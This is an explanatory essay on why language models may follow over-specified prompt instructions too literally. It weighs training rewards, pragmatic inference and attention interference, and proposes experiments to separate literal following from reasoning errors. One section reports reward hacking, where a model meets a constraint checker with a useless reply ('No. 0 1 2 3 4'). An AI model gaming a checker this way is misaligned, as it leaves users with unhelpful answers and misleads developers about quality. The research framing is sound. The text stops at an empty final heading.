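# Why capable language models may follow over-specified instructions literally, and how that differs from understanding the task

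## Over-specified instructions and what it means to understand a task

People who prompt a chat assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude often add steps to follow, style rules and length limits to their request, usually hoping for a better answer. An instruction is over-specified when it prescribes more method, rules or format than the writer's goal requires. Some capable language models do worse when a prompt contains such instructions. One explanation is that they follow the words literally where a looser reading would serve the writer better.

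Suppose someone planning a party asks, "How many pizzas do I need so that 14 people can have three slices each? Each pizza has eight slices." The guests need 42 slices. Five pizzas give 40 and six give 48, so the answer is six.

The same person could have written: "I want 14 people to have three slices each, and each pizza has eight slices. Work out how many pizzas I need. First multiply the people by the slices. Then divide by eight. Round to the nearest whole number. Reply with the number only." The multiplication and division steps do no harm, since almost any method would include them, but the rounding step produces the wrong answer. Forty-two divided by eight is 5.25, which rounds to five, and five pizzas leave the party two slices short. Following every step exactly defeats the purpose that the host stated at the start.

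The rounding rule is reasonable. It gives the right order for 13, 15 or 16 guests, and the host may have used it for years without trouble. It fails for 14 guests, a case the host did not consider when writing it.

Each of the four added sentences is a constraint, a single condition that the prompt places on the answer or the method. "Round to the nearest whole number" is also a procedural instruction, meaning one about how to do the work rather than what result the host wants. The intended task is what the writer of the prompt wants done, which here is ordering enough pizza. Literal following means acting on the words of an instruction where they differ from the intended task. The literal-reading answer is the one a person or model reaches by reading the prompt literally and making no mistakes, which here is five.

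An instruction can be detailed without being over-specified. Anthropic's guide *Prompting best practices* rates the bare request "Create an analytics dashboard" as less effective than a longer one that also asks for as many relevant features and interactions as possible. The extra sentence describes the result the writer wants. The host's rounding rule adds nothing about the result, because "three slices each" already settles which way to round.

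### How a model learns to follow instructions

Whether a model answers five or six depends partly on what its training rewarded. The usual account has four stages.

During pretraining, the model reads a very large body of text and repeatedly predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word. The training process adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce the error in these predictions. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) explains that the resulting base model completes text and does not follow instructions. It might continue the pizza request with more questions about the party.

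In instruction tuning, developers train the base model further on instructions paired with good responses, so that it learns to produce the example response when given the instruction. The examples show the model what an answer looks like, but they don't compare good answers with better ones.

In **preference training**, people, or other models standing in for them, judge which of several responses is better, and the model is rewarded for producing the kind they prefer. In the best-known version, reinforcement learning from human feedback, a separate reward model learns to predict those judgments, and its predictions are used as the reward.

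**Training with verifiable rewards.** A program checks the response against a fixed condition, such as a correct number or a word limit, and rewards it if it passes. *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the method under this name and applied it to mathematics and precise instruction following. The reward depends only on what the program checks. A program that checks for "6" would catch the host's problem, but one that checks only that the reply is a single number would also pass "5".

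The judge's criteria also matter. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) describes a preference pipeline in which GPT-4o scored candidate responses for helpfulness, truthfulness, honesty and instruction following. The pipeline averaged the four scores, took the highest-scoring response as the preferred one and drew the rejected one from the rest. A reply of "5" could score well on instruction following and badly on helpfulness, so its average would determine whether it was preferred. The stages also share tools. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (2025) uses the same checking programs to give rewards directly and to build preference pairs, in which one response meets every constraint and the other breaks at least one.

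Real training runs depart from the four-stage order. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a family of open models. Its developers trained the main versions on examples, preferences and verifiable rewards in turn, but they also trained a separate set with verifiable rewards directly from the base model, including one for precise instruction following. According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), developers often skip preference training when they want a model for checkable reasoning or for agent work, in which the model takes actions with software tools. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) adds that leading commercial models now go through many repeated rounds of training, and that their developers have not released full details. Outsiders therefore mostly cannot tell how much of a given commercial model's training rewarded satisfying the user and how much rewarded satisfying a checker.

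The later stages exist because early models made too little use of instructions. *Large Language Model Instruction Following* (Lou, Zhang and Yin, 2024) surveys this history. Researchers found that GPT-2, a 2019 model without instruction tuning, was poor at following the kind of directions given to crowd workers, which run to a paragraph or more and often list things to avoid. Even when the instructions were in the input, models tended to miss negations, warnings and limits on the form of the answer.

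Post-training, which covers all training after pretraining, changed this considerably. The best-known demonstration is the InstructGPT study by Ouyang and colleagues, described by Türkoğlu (2026) in *Large Language Models*. Human raters preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on human feedback to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, and judged the smaller model better at following stated constraints. For the largest models in the study, instruction tuning and preference training together used under 2 per cent of the computation that had gone into pretraining GPT-3. A fairly small amount of further training can therefore greatly change how a model treats the rules in a prompt, though it does not follow that the model has learned what rules are for.

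### Different faults, one wrong answer

A model receives the longer pizza request and replies "5". At least three different faults could lie behind that reply.

The model may have misread the goal. If it treated the prompt as a classroom exercise in rounding, or assumed that the host would not mind a small shortfall of food, then five is a sound answer.

A model that follows an instruction literally may still have identified the goal. For example, a model told to round to the nearest whole number might answer that a party needs five pizzas, even though it could state, if asked, that every guest should get three slices and that five pizzas are not enough. Possible reasons for following the rule anyway range from habits that training rewarded to a reasonable guess that the writer wanted the rule followed.

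The model may instead have reasoned badly. Suppose it sees that the host needs enough for everyone, so it sets the rounding rule aside and decides to round up. It then multiplies 14 by three, gets 40 instead of 42, and divides by eight to get exactly five. A mistake like this in working out the answer is a reasoning error, however the model read the prompt.

The three faults look the same because a final answer shows only the result of the work. The host's instruction to "Reply with the number only" makes this worse by removing the sentence or two in which the faults would have looked different. Someone scoring a thousand such replies against the correct answer would mark all of them wrong and could easily attribute every error to weak arithmetic.

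Identifying the fault matters because different faults need different remedies. If the model misread the goal, stating it more clearly should help. If the model knows the goal but follows the wording anyway, the host would do better to delete the rounding rule or say that the steps are only suggestions. None of these changes fixes a multiplication error. Telling the cases apart requires trying more than one prompt, for example a second version without the rule.

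OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, draws part of this distinction. It separates misunderstanding a task from understanding it but making mistakes in carrying it out. Its example of misunderstanding is an assistant that deletes all the files when a user says "clean up my desktop", and its examples of mistakes in execution include a wrong medication dosage. A model that knows the goal but still follows a rule that doesn't suit it does not fit neatly into either category. The *Model Spec* covers that case in a separate passage on respecting both the letter and the spirit of instructions.

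OpenAI revised its Model Spec in October 2026. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that the new list of risks groups failures that originate with the model under one heading, and he would have kept the older split. He seems right for diagnosing a wrong answer, since the host already knows that the model failed but not how.

### What counts as understanding the task

Task comprehension is the ability to identify the intended task and use it to decide how to act, including when a rule does not fit. This narrow definition is enough to study over-specified instructions, and it avoids the broader argument about whether language models have "understanding", which often stalls on what the word means.

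Put in terms of behaviour, a model that comprehends the pizza request can do the following:

- restate the goal, which is that 14 people get three slices each;
- spot that rounding to the nearest whole number can leave the party short;
- act on that, either by answering six or by pointing out that the steps give five and the guests need six.

A model may have one of these abilities without the others, and they are not equally good evidence of understanding. Restating the goal is weak evidence, because the host wrote it in the first sentence and a model can copy it. Spotting the bad rule when someone asks about it is better evidence, but a model might do that and still answer "5" when nobody asks. Only the action shows that the goal influenced the reply.

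A model can also act correctly without understanding the task. It would still answer six if it overlooked the rounding sentence or routinely ignored procedural instructions. Suppose the host adds that the shop sells single slices and that two extra slices are already on order. Five pizzas are now enough, so a model that understands the task should change its answer, while one that always rounds up will still answer six.

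On this definition, a model that can describe the host's goal perfectly but still orders five pizzas has only half of task comprehension, because it identifies the intended task but doesn't act on it. This strictness is practical, since the host cares about the order and gets no benefit from knowledge the model leaves unused. Some readers will still find it too strict, on the grounds that the model clearly understands the goal and is merely being obedient. The exception is when the model has good grounds to think the host wants the steps carried out exactly, whatever the result. Ordering five is then a judgment about what the intended task is, and that judgment may be correct.

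The definition concerns what a model does across a range of prompts, so a model could meet it in full with or without conscious understanding or any inner experience. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic acknowledges uncertainty about whether Claude might have "some kind of consciousness or moral status". Words such as "knows", "reads" and "obeys", when applied to a model, are shorthand for what information it can use and how it behaves.

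### When the words should win

A model can also stray too far from the wording of a request. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith et al., 2026), which describes the character and conduct Anthropic wants from Claude, asks the model to interpret requests "neither too literally nor too liberally". A user who asks for "a word that means happy" may want several options, so giving only one can be too literal. A user who asks for help with the flow of an essay probably does not want the argument rewritten, so rewriting it would be too liberal. OpenAI's revised text, as Mowshowitz quotes it, faults both a model that "follows instructions only literally" and one that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants".

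Sometimes the writer of an instruction wants its exact words followed even when they look wrong for the case at hand, and safety rules are the clearest example. Anthropic keeps a few absolute prohibitions for Claude because fixed rules make behaviour more predictable and easier to test, though it concedes that people or models can apply such rules badly in situations nobody foresaw. Askell and colleagues think clear rules make most sense when errors would be severe, when individual judgment may be unreliable, or when the lack of a firm commitment would invite manipulation. Whoever writes such a rule has accepted some poor results in odd cases in exchange for reliability.

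Similarly, a lawyer who asks for a clause word for word wants those exact words, because a court may treat a change of wording as a change of meaning. Exact formats matter because, as OpenAI notes, software often reads a model's output and typically needs it in a precise form. If the reply to the host's prompt goes to an automatic ordering system, "Reply with the number only" is essential, because an added explanation could break the order. Anthropic recommends numbered steps when their order or completeness matters.

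A rule can serve its purpose even when it frustrates the user. In one of OpenAI's examples, the developer of a tutoring service tells the model to give a student hints but never the full solution. The student then tells the model to ignore those instructions and solve the problem. OpenAI wants the model to keep giving hints, because the developer's instructions outrank the student's and the service is meant to help the student learn algebra.

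In all these cases, keeping to the words is part of the intended task. The pizza order is different because the host gains nothing from having the rounding rule obeyed, and the prompt contains the evidence for this. Many real prompts don't include such evidence. If the prompt had the rounding rule but not the sentence about three slices each, five might be exactly what a thrifty host wants. When intent is unclear, OpenAI's 2025 guidance was to give a robust answer or a safe guess where possible, state the assumptions, and ask when appropriate. A model that may reply only with a number can't state its assumptions or ask a question.

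## Reasons a capable model might overweight or discount detailed instructions

Researchers have proposed several reasons why a capable model might give a detailed rule too much weight, and their results suggest others. Training may reward compliance that is easy to check. The model may treat every detail as meaningful, as a cooperative listener would. Prompts with many rules may differ from those it trained on, or the rules may draw its attention away from the problem. Models may also learn to do the opposite and discount detail that looks superfluous. More than one of these explanations could apply to the same model, since different stages of training can have conflicting effects.

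### Rewards for what a program can check

A program can check instantly and without error whether a reply stays under 100 words. Scoring how well the reply served its user requires judgment, so it is slow and the scores are noisy. Training strengthens whatever earned reward, so over many rounds it pushes the model steadily towards keeping rules, and more weakly and less consistently towards serving their purpose. This can explain the pizza order only if the habit also spreads to rules that no program ever checked.

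A small calculation shows how the push arises. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (Yoon, Seo and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual program-checked reward as the share of a prompt's constraints that the response passes. A program can check only two of the host's four constraints from the reply: whether it is just a number, and whether that number is 5.25 rounded to the nearest whole. A reply of "5" passes both and earns 1, while "6" passes only the first and earns 0.5.

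A judge then gives one more point unless they notice that the guests won't have enough. For illustration, we can assume the judge notices three times in ten.

- "5" earns 1 from the program and 0.7 on average from the judge, which makes 1.7.
- "6" earns 0.5 from the program and 1 from the judge, which makes 1.5.

Training on these rewards favours five pizzas, even though the judge prefers six whenever they notice the difference. Six would earn a higher reward only if the judge noticed the shortfall more than half the time. The developer could give the judge's verdict more weight, but with a judge this inattentive, it would need to be worth about 1.7 points for six to earn as much as five.

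There is good evidence that models can be pushed to satisfy a constraint at the expense of the answer. Yoon and colleagues gave DeepSeek V4 Pro a request that it normally answered well, but required the response to contain exactly five numbers. The model replied only "No. 0 1 2 3 4," which meets the requirement. Three language models acting as judges gave this reply an average of 2.00 out of 10, against 9.33 for the answer without the constraint. When the researchers trained small models on program checks alone, average constraint satisfaction rose from 27 to 45 out of 100, but answer quality fell from 4.5 to 3.0 out of 10.

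This is only indirect evidence about literal following, though. A model that followed the DeepSeek prompt literally would still have answered the request, because the prompt asked for that too. A model that neglects a request in order to satisfy a checker might not obey a rule that defeats the request, and vice versa.

Developers can also add a check on intent. *IFDECORATOR* (2025) describes rewarding a response only if it passes the constraint checks and is separately judged to fulfil the instruction's purpose. That should catch replies like DeepSeek's. It would not help with the pizza order, where "5" fails on intent and "6" fails on rounding, so both earn zero and training favours neither. *VerIF* (2025) reports that general and mathematical ability survived reinforcement learning on constraints when a reasoning model did part of the checking, so this kind of training does not have to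 reduce quality.

Comparing one model before and after the program-checked stage could count against this hypothesis. If both versions are equally likely to follow rules that defeat the task's purpose, the checks are not the cause. The public Olmo 3 models allow this comparison, although their reinforcement learning stage also covers other skills.

### A reader who assumes every detail has a point

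The philosopher H. P. Grice argued that conversation depends on cooperation. People expect each contribution to suit the purpose of the exchange, and Grice (1975), in *Logic and Conversation*, sorted the more specific expectations into four groups of maxims:

- **Quantity:** give as much information as the purpose requires, and no more.
- **Quality:** try to be truthful, which means not asserting what you believe is false or lack evidence for.
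- **Relation:** be relevant.
- **Manner:** be clear, brief and orderly, and avoid ambiguity.

Grice thought the same expectations govern practical help. Someone who needs four screws while mending a car expects a helper to hand over four, not two or six.

Listeners use these expectations to work out what speakers mean beyond their words. In one of Grice's examples, a man asks how a mutual friend is getting on in a new job at a bank, and is told that the friend likes his colleagues "and he hasn't been to prison yet". People wouldn't normally mention that, so the listener looks for a reason, perhaps that the friend is the type to be tempted. Grice was unsure whether saying too much breaks a maxim or merely wastes time, but he noticed that it can mislead, because hearers may think the extra information has a particular point.

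Something similar could happen when a model reads an over-specified prompt. On the ordinary reading, a rule may add nothing because a competent solver would behave that way anyway. If the model treats the writer as cooperative, it may settle on a reading in which the rule does add something, and that reading is usually stricter.

People do read redundant remarks this way. Kravtchenko and Demberg (2022), in *Informationally redundant utterances elicit pragmatic inferences*, ran three experiments with 700 participants each. The participants read short stories in which, for example, John goes shopping, and rated how often he usually pays the cashier. When the story didn't mention paying, the average rating was about 86 out of 100. When a character added "He paid the cashier!", it fell to 72, as if paying must be unusual for John. With a full stop instead of the exclamation mark, it fell only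 to 80, so emphasis strengthened the effect.

Prompt writers use plenty of emphasis. Khan (2025), in *You Don't Need Prompt Engineering Anymore*, gave models school mathematics problems with a set of rules, one of which was that the model "must NOT use any outside common sense". A reader can interpret that rule formally, as an instruction to take every phrase at face value and assume nothing, or in the ordinary sense, as an instruction just to leave out irrelevant facts.

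Bayes' rule gives the probability of the formal reading once the reader has seen the rule:

P(formal | rule) = P(rule | formal) × P(formal) ÷ [P(rule | formal) × P(formal) + P(rule | ordinary) × P(ordinary)]

The numbers that follow are illustrative, and nobody has measured them. Suppose that only 5 per cent of people who set such problems want the formal reading, so the prior is 0.05. Someone who wants it writes the rule with probability 0.5. Someone who doesn't want it writes the rule anyway, out of carelessness or habit, with probability 0.05. Then:

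(0.5 × 0.05) ÷ (0.5 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 0.95) = 0.025 ÷ 0.0725 ≈ 0.34

The formal reading has gone from very unlikely to a serious possibility, but a reader who picks the likelier reading will still use common sense. Now suppose careless rule-writing is rarer, with probability 0.01:

(0.5 × 0.05) ÷ (0.5 × 0.05 + 0.01 × 0.95) = 0.025 ÷ 0.0345 ≈ 0.72

The same reader should now take the rule formally. The rule and the prior are unchanged, and only the reader's estimate of how often people write rules they don't mean is different. The formal reading becomes the more likely one once someone who wants the rule is more than 19 times as likely to write it as someone who doesn't.

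A reader who understands people well can therefore still interpret instructions too literally. The reader in this example knows that hardly anyone wants the formal reading and reasons correctly from the evidence, but overestimates how careful prompt writers are. If models behave like this, their mistake is about how people write prompts. People may paste in old templates, or add a rule after one bad answer and never delete it.

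A stated reason can change which reading is more likely. Suppose the writer adds "so that you don't invent figures", and someone who wants the ordinary reading is six times as likely to give that reason as someone who wants the formal one. The probability of the formal reading then drops from 0.72 to about 0.30.

It is less clear that language models reason about writers in this way. In *Hey, guess what*, Chi, Choi and colleagues (2026) tested five model families on redundant remarks like the one about John. The models that drew the human inference were mainly large ones that reasoned before answering. Most of the others disagreed with people about which events are typical, and a model that doesn't recognize a remark as redundant has no reason to look for an explanation. *Modeling individual and item differences in atypicality inferences with ACT-R* (2026) describes earlier work in which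 people with higher reasoning ability drew the inference more often. Both findings fit the idea that better readers could be more literal about unnecessary rules. But they concern beliefs about other people's habits, and none of the participants were given a rule to follow.

The maxims also don't always favour the rule. They often conflict with one another, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* points out, and so can two details in one prompt. In the pizza prompt, "round to the nearest whole number" fully serves its purpose only if the host wants exactly that, while "three slices each" does so only if nobody goes short. A reader who assumes that both details matter still has to decide which one to prioritise.

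A model may follow detailed instructions literally because it assumes the writer had a particular reason for including them. One way to test this is to tell the model that a template attaches the same rules to every problem, whether or not they fit. A cooperative reader should then stop looking for a particular reason behind them. If the model still follows the rules just as literally, it probably wasn't reasoning about the writer.

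### Prompts unlike those used in training

Khan found that the rules helped the older GPT-4o, but GPT-5 was less accurate with them than with a plain request to think step by step. Khan conjectures that this is because the requests human evaluators write for preference training are mostly simple and conversational. A prompt that calls the model a "pure mathematical reasoning engine" and then lists numbered prohibitions is unlike those requests, so what the model learned in training may carry over less well. Researchers call this mismatch between training and use a distributional shift.

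Khan gives no data on what evaluators write and says only that simple instructions seem likely. The conjecture is also harder to believe of models that have trained on many rule-heavy prompts. One public training set, which Yoon and colleagues used, contains 95,373 prompts with one to five constraints each. However, those prompts are for training in which programs check the responses. A model could know the style well but have seen it mainly where compliance earned the reward, in which case checkable rewards would again be the explanation.

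A bigger problem is that unfamiliarity would explain why the answers got worse, but not why they went wrong in a particular way. A model confused by an unfamiliar prompt should make many kinds of errors, including arithmetic ones. Khan describes GPT-5's errors under the rules as over-literal, which suggests that the content of the rules mattered more than their style. GPT-4o had also been through preference training, yet the same rules helped it.

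One test is to rephrase the same rules in a friendlier style, such as "Please stick to the numbers in the question, and don't assume anything it doesn't tell you." If accuracy falls just as far, the formal style isn't the cause.

### Rules that compete with the problem

Most language models use a mechanism called attention to draw on earlier text. As the model produces each token, it gives every earlier token a weight, and tokens with larger weights have more influence on what comes next. The weights within one attention calculation add up to one, so weight given to a rule is not available for the problem. Written reasoning could suffer similarly if the model keeps stopping to check its word count or tone while working out the answer.

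If that is what happens, adding a constraint can lower task performance even when a correct answer already meets it. This effect is called interference. Qi, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested for it directly in *On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving*. They took problems that a model had already solved, turned features of its successful answers into constraints, and set the problems again with those constraints added. Claude Sonnet 4.5 still solved 91.4 per cent of them on average, while Qwen2.5-1.5B, a much smaller model, solved 64.1 per cent. Models also put more attention on the constraints in failed attempts than in successful ones.

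The attention result fits the hypothesis but doesn't establish it. A large model runs many attention calculations side by side, each with its own weights, so a rule can dominate one of them while others still attend to the problem. The cause could also run the other way, if a model attends more to the rules after its reasoning has already gone wrong.

Competition also doesn't explain over-literal answers well. It should cause ordinary reasoning errors, such as dropping a step or miscopying a number, and there is no particular reason it would lead to the literal-reading answer. The hypothesis also doesn't easily fit Khan's results, since a stronger model should have more capacity to spare, yet GPT-5 was the one the rules held back.

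Some added constraints even help. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) reports that larger models did worse than smaller ones on 7.7 per cent of benchmark problems under standard prompts. On those problems, asking for brevity put the larger models ahead. If every constraint only used up capacity, adding one should not have helped. A defender of the capacity hypothesis could reply that a brevity rule saves more capacity than it uses, because it cuts out long reasoning in which large models make mistakes. That may be right, but a hypothesis that allows constraints to help or to hurt needs an independent way to predict which will happen.

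The clearest evidence against competition would be a model that performs as well with harmless rules as without them, but still follows a rule literally when doing so defeats the task's purpose. The presence of rules alone could not explain its errors, because they would depend on what the rules ask for.

### The comparison with human experts

Guidance can hold back skilled people too. *The expertise reversal effect* (Sweller, Ayres and colleagues, 2003) reviews teaching methods that work very well for beginners but lose their benefit, or do harm, with more experienced learners. Learning and the Brain's *One Size Doesn't Fit All* summarises a 2025 meta-analysis by Tetzlaff and colleagues of 60 studies with almost 6,000 participants. Learners with little prior knowledge did better with high support, by about half a standard deviation, while those with a lot did better with low support, by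 a little over 0.4 of a standard deviation.

Khan makes a similar comparison, noting that experts often perform worse when they have to spell out and follow explicit steps. The comparison holds because in both cases the same guidance helps weaker performers and hinders stronger ones.

The analogy fails because an experienced cook is free to ignore a beginner's recipe, and loses mainly some time and perhaps some concentration by reading it. A model's developers have trained it to act on the instructions in its prompt, and in much of that training, ignoring them would have earned it less reward. The model may therefore do worse by following guidance that the cook could have ignored.

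The two sets of studies also measure different things. Education researchers measure what people learn from guidance, while prompting experiments measure how well a model answers when given guidance, which makes no lasting change to the model. One explanation for the human effect is that heavy support reduces experts' sense of autonomy and therefore their motivation, which has no obvious counterpart in a model. The human research makes it less surprising that guidance can backfire in models, but it gives little help in choosing between explanations.

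### Learning to skip superfluous detail

Models may also learn to discount some instructions, as the cook does with the recipe. Khan leaves open whether advanced models have learned to "ignore" overly detailed instructions.

Preference training could teach a model to discount some instructions. People's prompts contain details they don't care about, such as a line left over from an old template or a formatting rule they wouldn't mind seeing broken. When evaluators compare two responses, they may choose the more useful one even if it breaks such a rule. Over many comparisons, the model learns that some instructions matter little. More capable models should be better at picking up cues about which rules people care about.

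A model that discounts detail in this way would get the pizza order right. But it would also drop a rule that matters for reasons not stated in the prompt, such as a number-only format that an ordering system depends on.

Discounting and checkable rewards have opposite effects on how closely a model follows instructions, but both could shape the same model. It might then follow word limits closely, which programs check, and instructions about tone loosely, which they usually don't. A study that counted broken rules without sorting them by type would miss this difference and might make the model look moderately compliant with all instructions.

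A model may fail to use a rule because it overlooks the rule or because it discounts it as superfluous. The early models that missed negations and warnings were overlooking them rather than discounting them. A researcher could tell these causes apart by putting the same rule in two prompts, one where breaking the rule would hurt the user and one where breaking it would make no difference. A model that discounts superfluous detail should follow the rule more often in the first prompt. If it breaks the rule equally often in both, it is more likely to be overlooking it.

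Khan's results are mixed on this point. GPT-5 scored exactly the same with the rules as with the bare question, as we would expect if it had ignored the rules completely. But the wrong answers Khan describes closely follow the wording of the rules, and a model that had ignored the rules would not have produced them.

### Where the predictions differ

Rules with reasons are especially useful for separating these hypotheses. A cooperative reader learns something about the writer from a reason, but the reason doesn't change what a program would accept, and it gives an overloaded model more text to handle. Rules that a correct answer already meets help isolate how much the mere presence of rules in the prompt hurts performance.

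| Hypothesis | Stronger models | Harmless rules | Rules given with reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training rewards checkable compliance | More literal if they have had more program-checked training; greater ability alone changes little | No loss of correct answers from literal following, though other parts of the answer may get thinner | Little change |
| A cooperative reader assumes details matter | More literal about rules that seem unnecessary, unless they also expect careless prompts | Some loss when the model reads in a point that isn't there, especially if the rule is emphatic | Less literal when the reason shows that the rule doesn't fit the case; more literal when it shows that strictness matters |
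| Rule-heavy prompts are unfamiliar | Depends on the range of prompts in training | Some loss if the style is formal; little if the same rules are conversational | Less loss if the reason makes the prompt sound more natural |
| Constraints compete with the problem | Smaller loss | Some loss, usually larger with more rules | No improvement, and perhaps a slightly larger loss |
| Models discount superfluous detail | Fewer literal-reading answers and more dropped rules | Little or no loss | Closer adherence when the reason shows that the rule matters |

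## How a test can tell literal rule-following from a reasoning error

One of the wrong answers that Khan describes as over-literal is easy to check by hand. The question comes from GSM8K, a widely used set of school mathematics word problems. In Khan's version, Suzy's iPhone is one year old, Ben's is "two times older than" Suzy's, and Brandon's is "four times older than" Ben's. The task is to find the age of Brandon's phone.

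In everyday English, "two times older" usually means "twice as old". In *Curious times*, a brainteaser from Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, a girl tells her father "You're four times older than me", and in the solution he was four times her age. On this reading, Ben's phone is two years old and Brandon's is eight, the answer in GSM8K's key.

But "older than" normally introduces a difference. A phone two years older than a one-year-old phone is three, so a strict reader could take "two times older" to mean older by two times Suzy's one year, which also makes three. This is the additive reading. Because the question has two comparisons, there are four ways to combine the readings:

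| How old Ben's phone is | How old Brandon's phone is | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Twice Suzy's age: 2 | Four times Ben's age: 4 × 2 | 8 |
| Twice Suzy's age: 2 | Ben's age plus four times Ben's age: 2 + 8 | 10 |
| Suzy's age plus twice Suzy's age: 3 | Four times Ben's age: 4 × 3 | 12 |
| Suzy's age plus twice Suzy's age: 3 | Ben's age plus four times Ben's age: 3 + 12 | 15 |

None of the four contains an arithmetic mistake. GPT-5 answered 8 when Khan asked it only to think step by step, and 12 under rules that banned outside common sense. So 12 could come from correct reasoning on an unusual reading of the problem.

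The answer Khan reports, 12, is odd, though, because a reader strict enough to add at the first comparison should also add at the second and reach 15. In the excerpt of its reasoning that Khan prints, GPT-5 does add both times. It calculates that Ben's phone is three years old and Brandon's is 15, then starts to recalculate, and the excerpt ends partway through the same sum.

The dataset probably explains the mismatch. In GSM8K, Brandon's iPhone is "four times as old as" Ben's, and only Ben's is "two times older than" Suzy's. "Four times as old as" has no additive reading, so the original question has two possible answers, 8 and 12. If GPT-5 saw the original wording, a consistently literal reader would answer 12, and the error is in the printed question and transcript. Khan doesn't mention the difference in wording, so this is a guess, but it fits the reported answer better than anything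 in the transcript does.

The scoring program may also have misread the reply, which is always worth ruling out. In a small trial run, Khan's first program took the last number in each reply as the answer and misread about 15 per cent of them. It would have recorded "160 minutes (2 hours and 40 minutes)" as 40. Khan fixed this before the main experiments.

### Six tests

An answer of just "12" could come from literal rule-following, a misread goal or an error in the working. The following tests would help to tell these apart. They use the phone question in GSM8K's wording unless stated otherwise.

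1. Work out the literal-reading answer before running the model. Here it is 12. Arithmetic slips should scatter over many numbers, so a model that says 12 nearly every time it goes wrong is probably reading literally. The prediction has to come first, because anyone who starts from the model's answer to Khan's version can find a reading to fit 8, 10, 12 or 15. Even a successful prediction leaves open why the model chose that reading, and coincidences can spoil it, as when a multiplication slip in the pizza order also gave five. It helps to choose numbers for which the likely slips land somewhere else.

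2. Remove one rule at a time, on the same questions. Khan's prompt told the model to use only the numbers and relationships given, to avoid outside common sense, to show every step and to mark the final answer. If the answer changes from 12 to 8 when the common-sense rule goes, that rule was responsible. If nothing changes, the rule may still matter, since "use only the numbers and relationships given" might be enough to keep the strict reading in place. Adding each rule by itself to the bare question would catch this. Khan compared whole prompts and left such experiments to future work. They can identify the rule that does the damage, but not how it does it.

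3. Add a harmless rule as a control. "Give the age in years" asks for something that a correct answer already does. If it costs as many correct answers as the common-sense rule, the problem is interference, and the content of the common-sense rule hardly matters. The control should match the original in length and tone, or the comparison is unfair. A model that copes perfectly well with the harmless rule could still find the common-sense rule distracting for some other reason, so a clean result weakens the case for interference without proving literal following.

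4. Ask the model separately what the writer wants. In a new conversation, a researcher could show it the whole prompt, rules included, and ask what the writer most likely means by "two times older". A model that says "twice as old" but still answers 12 when solving the problem can identify the intended task and has failed to act on it. One that explains the phrase additively has probably misread the goal. The new conversation matters because the question draws attention to the troublesome phrase. It also limits the test, since a model may recognize the right meaning only when someone points at the phrase. Probes, which look for information in a model's internal activations, are one attempt to get around this.

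5. State the rule's purpose and see whether the answer changes. With "These rules are here to stop you inventing quantities", a model that uses the purpose should answer 8. With "This exercise teaches students to take comparisons exactly as worded", it should answer 12. Both versions are necessary. A move to 8 under the first could just mean that any extra sentence dilutes the rules, but that wouldn't explain a move to 12 under the second. If the answer never moves, the result is hard to interpret, because the model might be ignoring the purpose or might not see that it bears on this phrase.

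6. Vary difficulty and ambiguity independently. Replacing "two times older than" with "twice as old as" removes the ambiguity and leaves the arithmetic alone. Making Suzy's phone 17 months old does the reverse, and the two readings then give 136 and 204 months. Reasoning errors should become more common with the harder numbers, whichever wording the question uses. The literal-reading answer should appear only with the ambiguous wording. In practice the two are hard to separate completely, because choosing between readings is itself work, and a model that is busy with difficult arithmetic might settle for the most literal one.

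The strongest case for literal following would combine several of these results. The model would repeatedly answer 12, switch to 8 when the common-sense rule is removed or the wording is made clear, and be unaffected by a harmless rule. It would also have to explain the phrase correctly when asked, to show that it understood the intended meaning. A weak reasoner's wrong answers would vary widely and become more frequent as the arithmetic got harder, with or without the rules.

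### Why one run on one prompt is not enough

Questions often differ in difficulty by more than any prompt can make up for. If one prompt gets an easier batch than another, it will look better just because of the questions. Giving every prompt the same questions and comparing the results question by question avoids this problem.

McNemar's test is a standard way to do this for answers that are either right or wrong. Khan gave GPT-4o the same 100 problems twice, and it solved 97 with the rules and 93 with a plain request to think step by step. Khan also mentions four problems that GPT-4o solved only with the rules, which is enough to fill in the rest of the table:

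| | Right with plain request | Wrong with plain request |
|---|---|---|
| Right with rules | 93 | 4 |
| Wrong with rules | 0 | 3 |

The prompts had the same result on 96 problems, and those problems can't help to decide which prompt is better. That leaves four. If the prompts were really equally good, each of the four would be as likely to favour one as the other, like a coin toss. The probability that all four would fall the same way, in either direction, is:

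2 × (1/2)⁴ = 0.125

A gap this large would therefore appear by luck about one time in eight. If the split had been six problems to none, the probability would have been about 0.03, below the customary threshold of 0.05. So a four-point lead on 100 problems is weak evidence that the rules helped.

The same reasoning gives stronger evidence of a difference in Khan's larger run, in which GPT-5 got 79 of 1,317 problems wrong with the rules and 48 wrong with the plain request. Khan doesn't report how many problems it got wrong with both prompts. But even in the least favourable case, where there were none, a split of 79 to 48 would happen by chance less than one time in a hundred. McNemar's test can establish a difference like this, but not whether literal rule-following caused it.

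A model normally chooses each token partly at random, so the same prompt might produce 8 on one run and 12 on the next. Khan ran each prompt once per problem with the randomness turned off. That makes results easier to reproduce, but it hides how likely the model was to give a different answer. A model that favours 12 over 8 by 51% to 49% would give the same answer as one that favours it by 99% to 1%, though a trivial change to the prompt could switch the first model's answer to 8. Twenty runs with the randomness on would show the difference. Because all twenty runs test the same question, a researcher should average them before comparing across questions.

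A test should also try several phrasings of the instruction. In *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following*, Farajidizaji and Raina (2026) told models to report the opposite of a text's true sentiment, and phrased the instruction in three ways. On sentences from financial news, one mid-sized model failed to comply 57 per cent of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 47 points across the three phrasings. With a spread that wide, the failure rate must have been below 10 per cent for one phrasing and above 80 per cent for another. Someone who tried only one phrasing could have concluded either that the model obeys such instructions or that it ignores them.

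### Why the written reasoning is weak evidence

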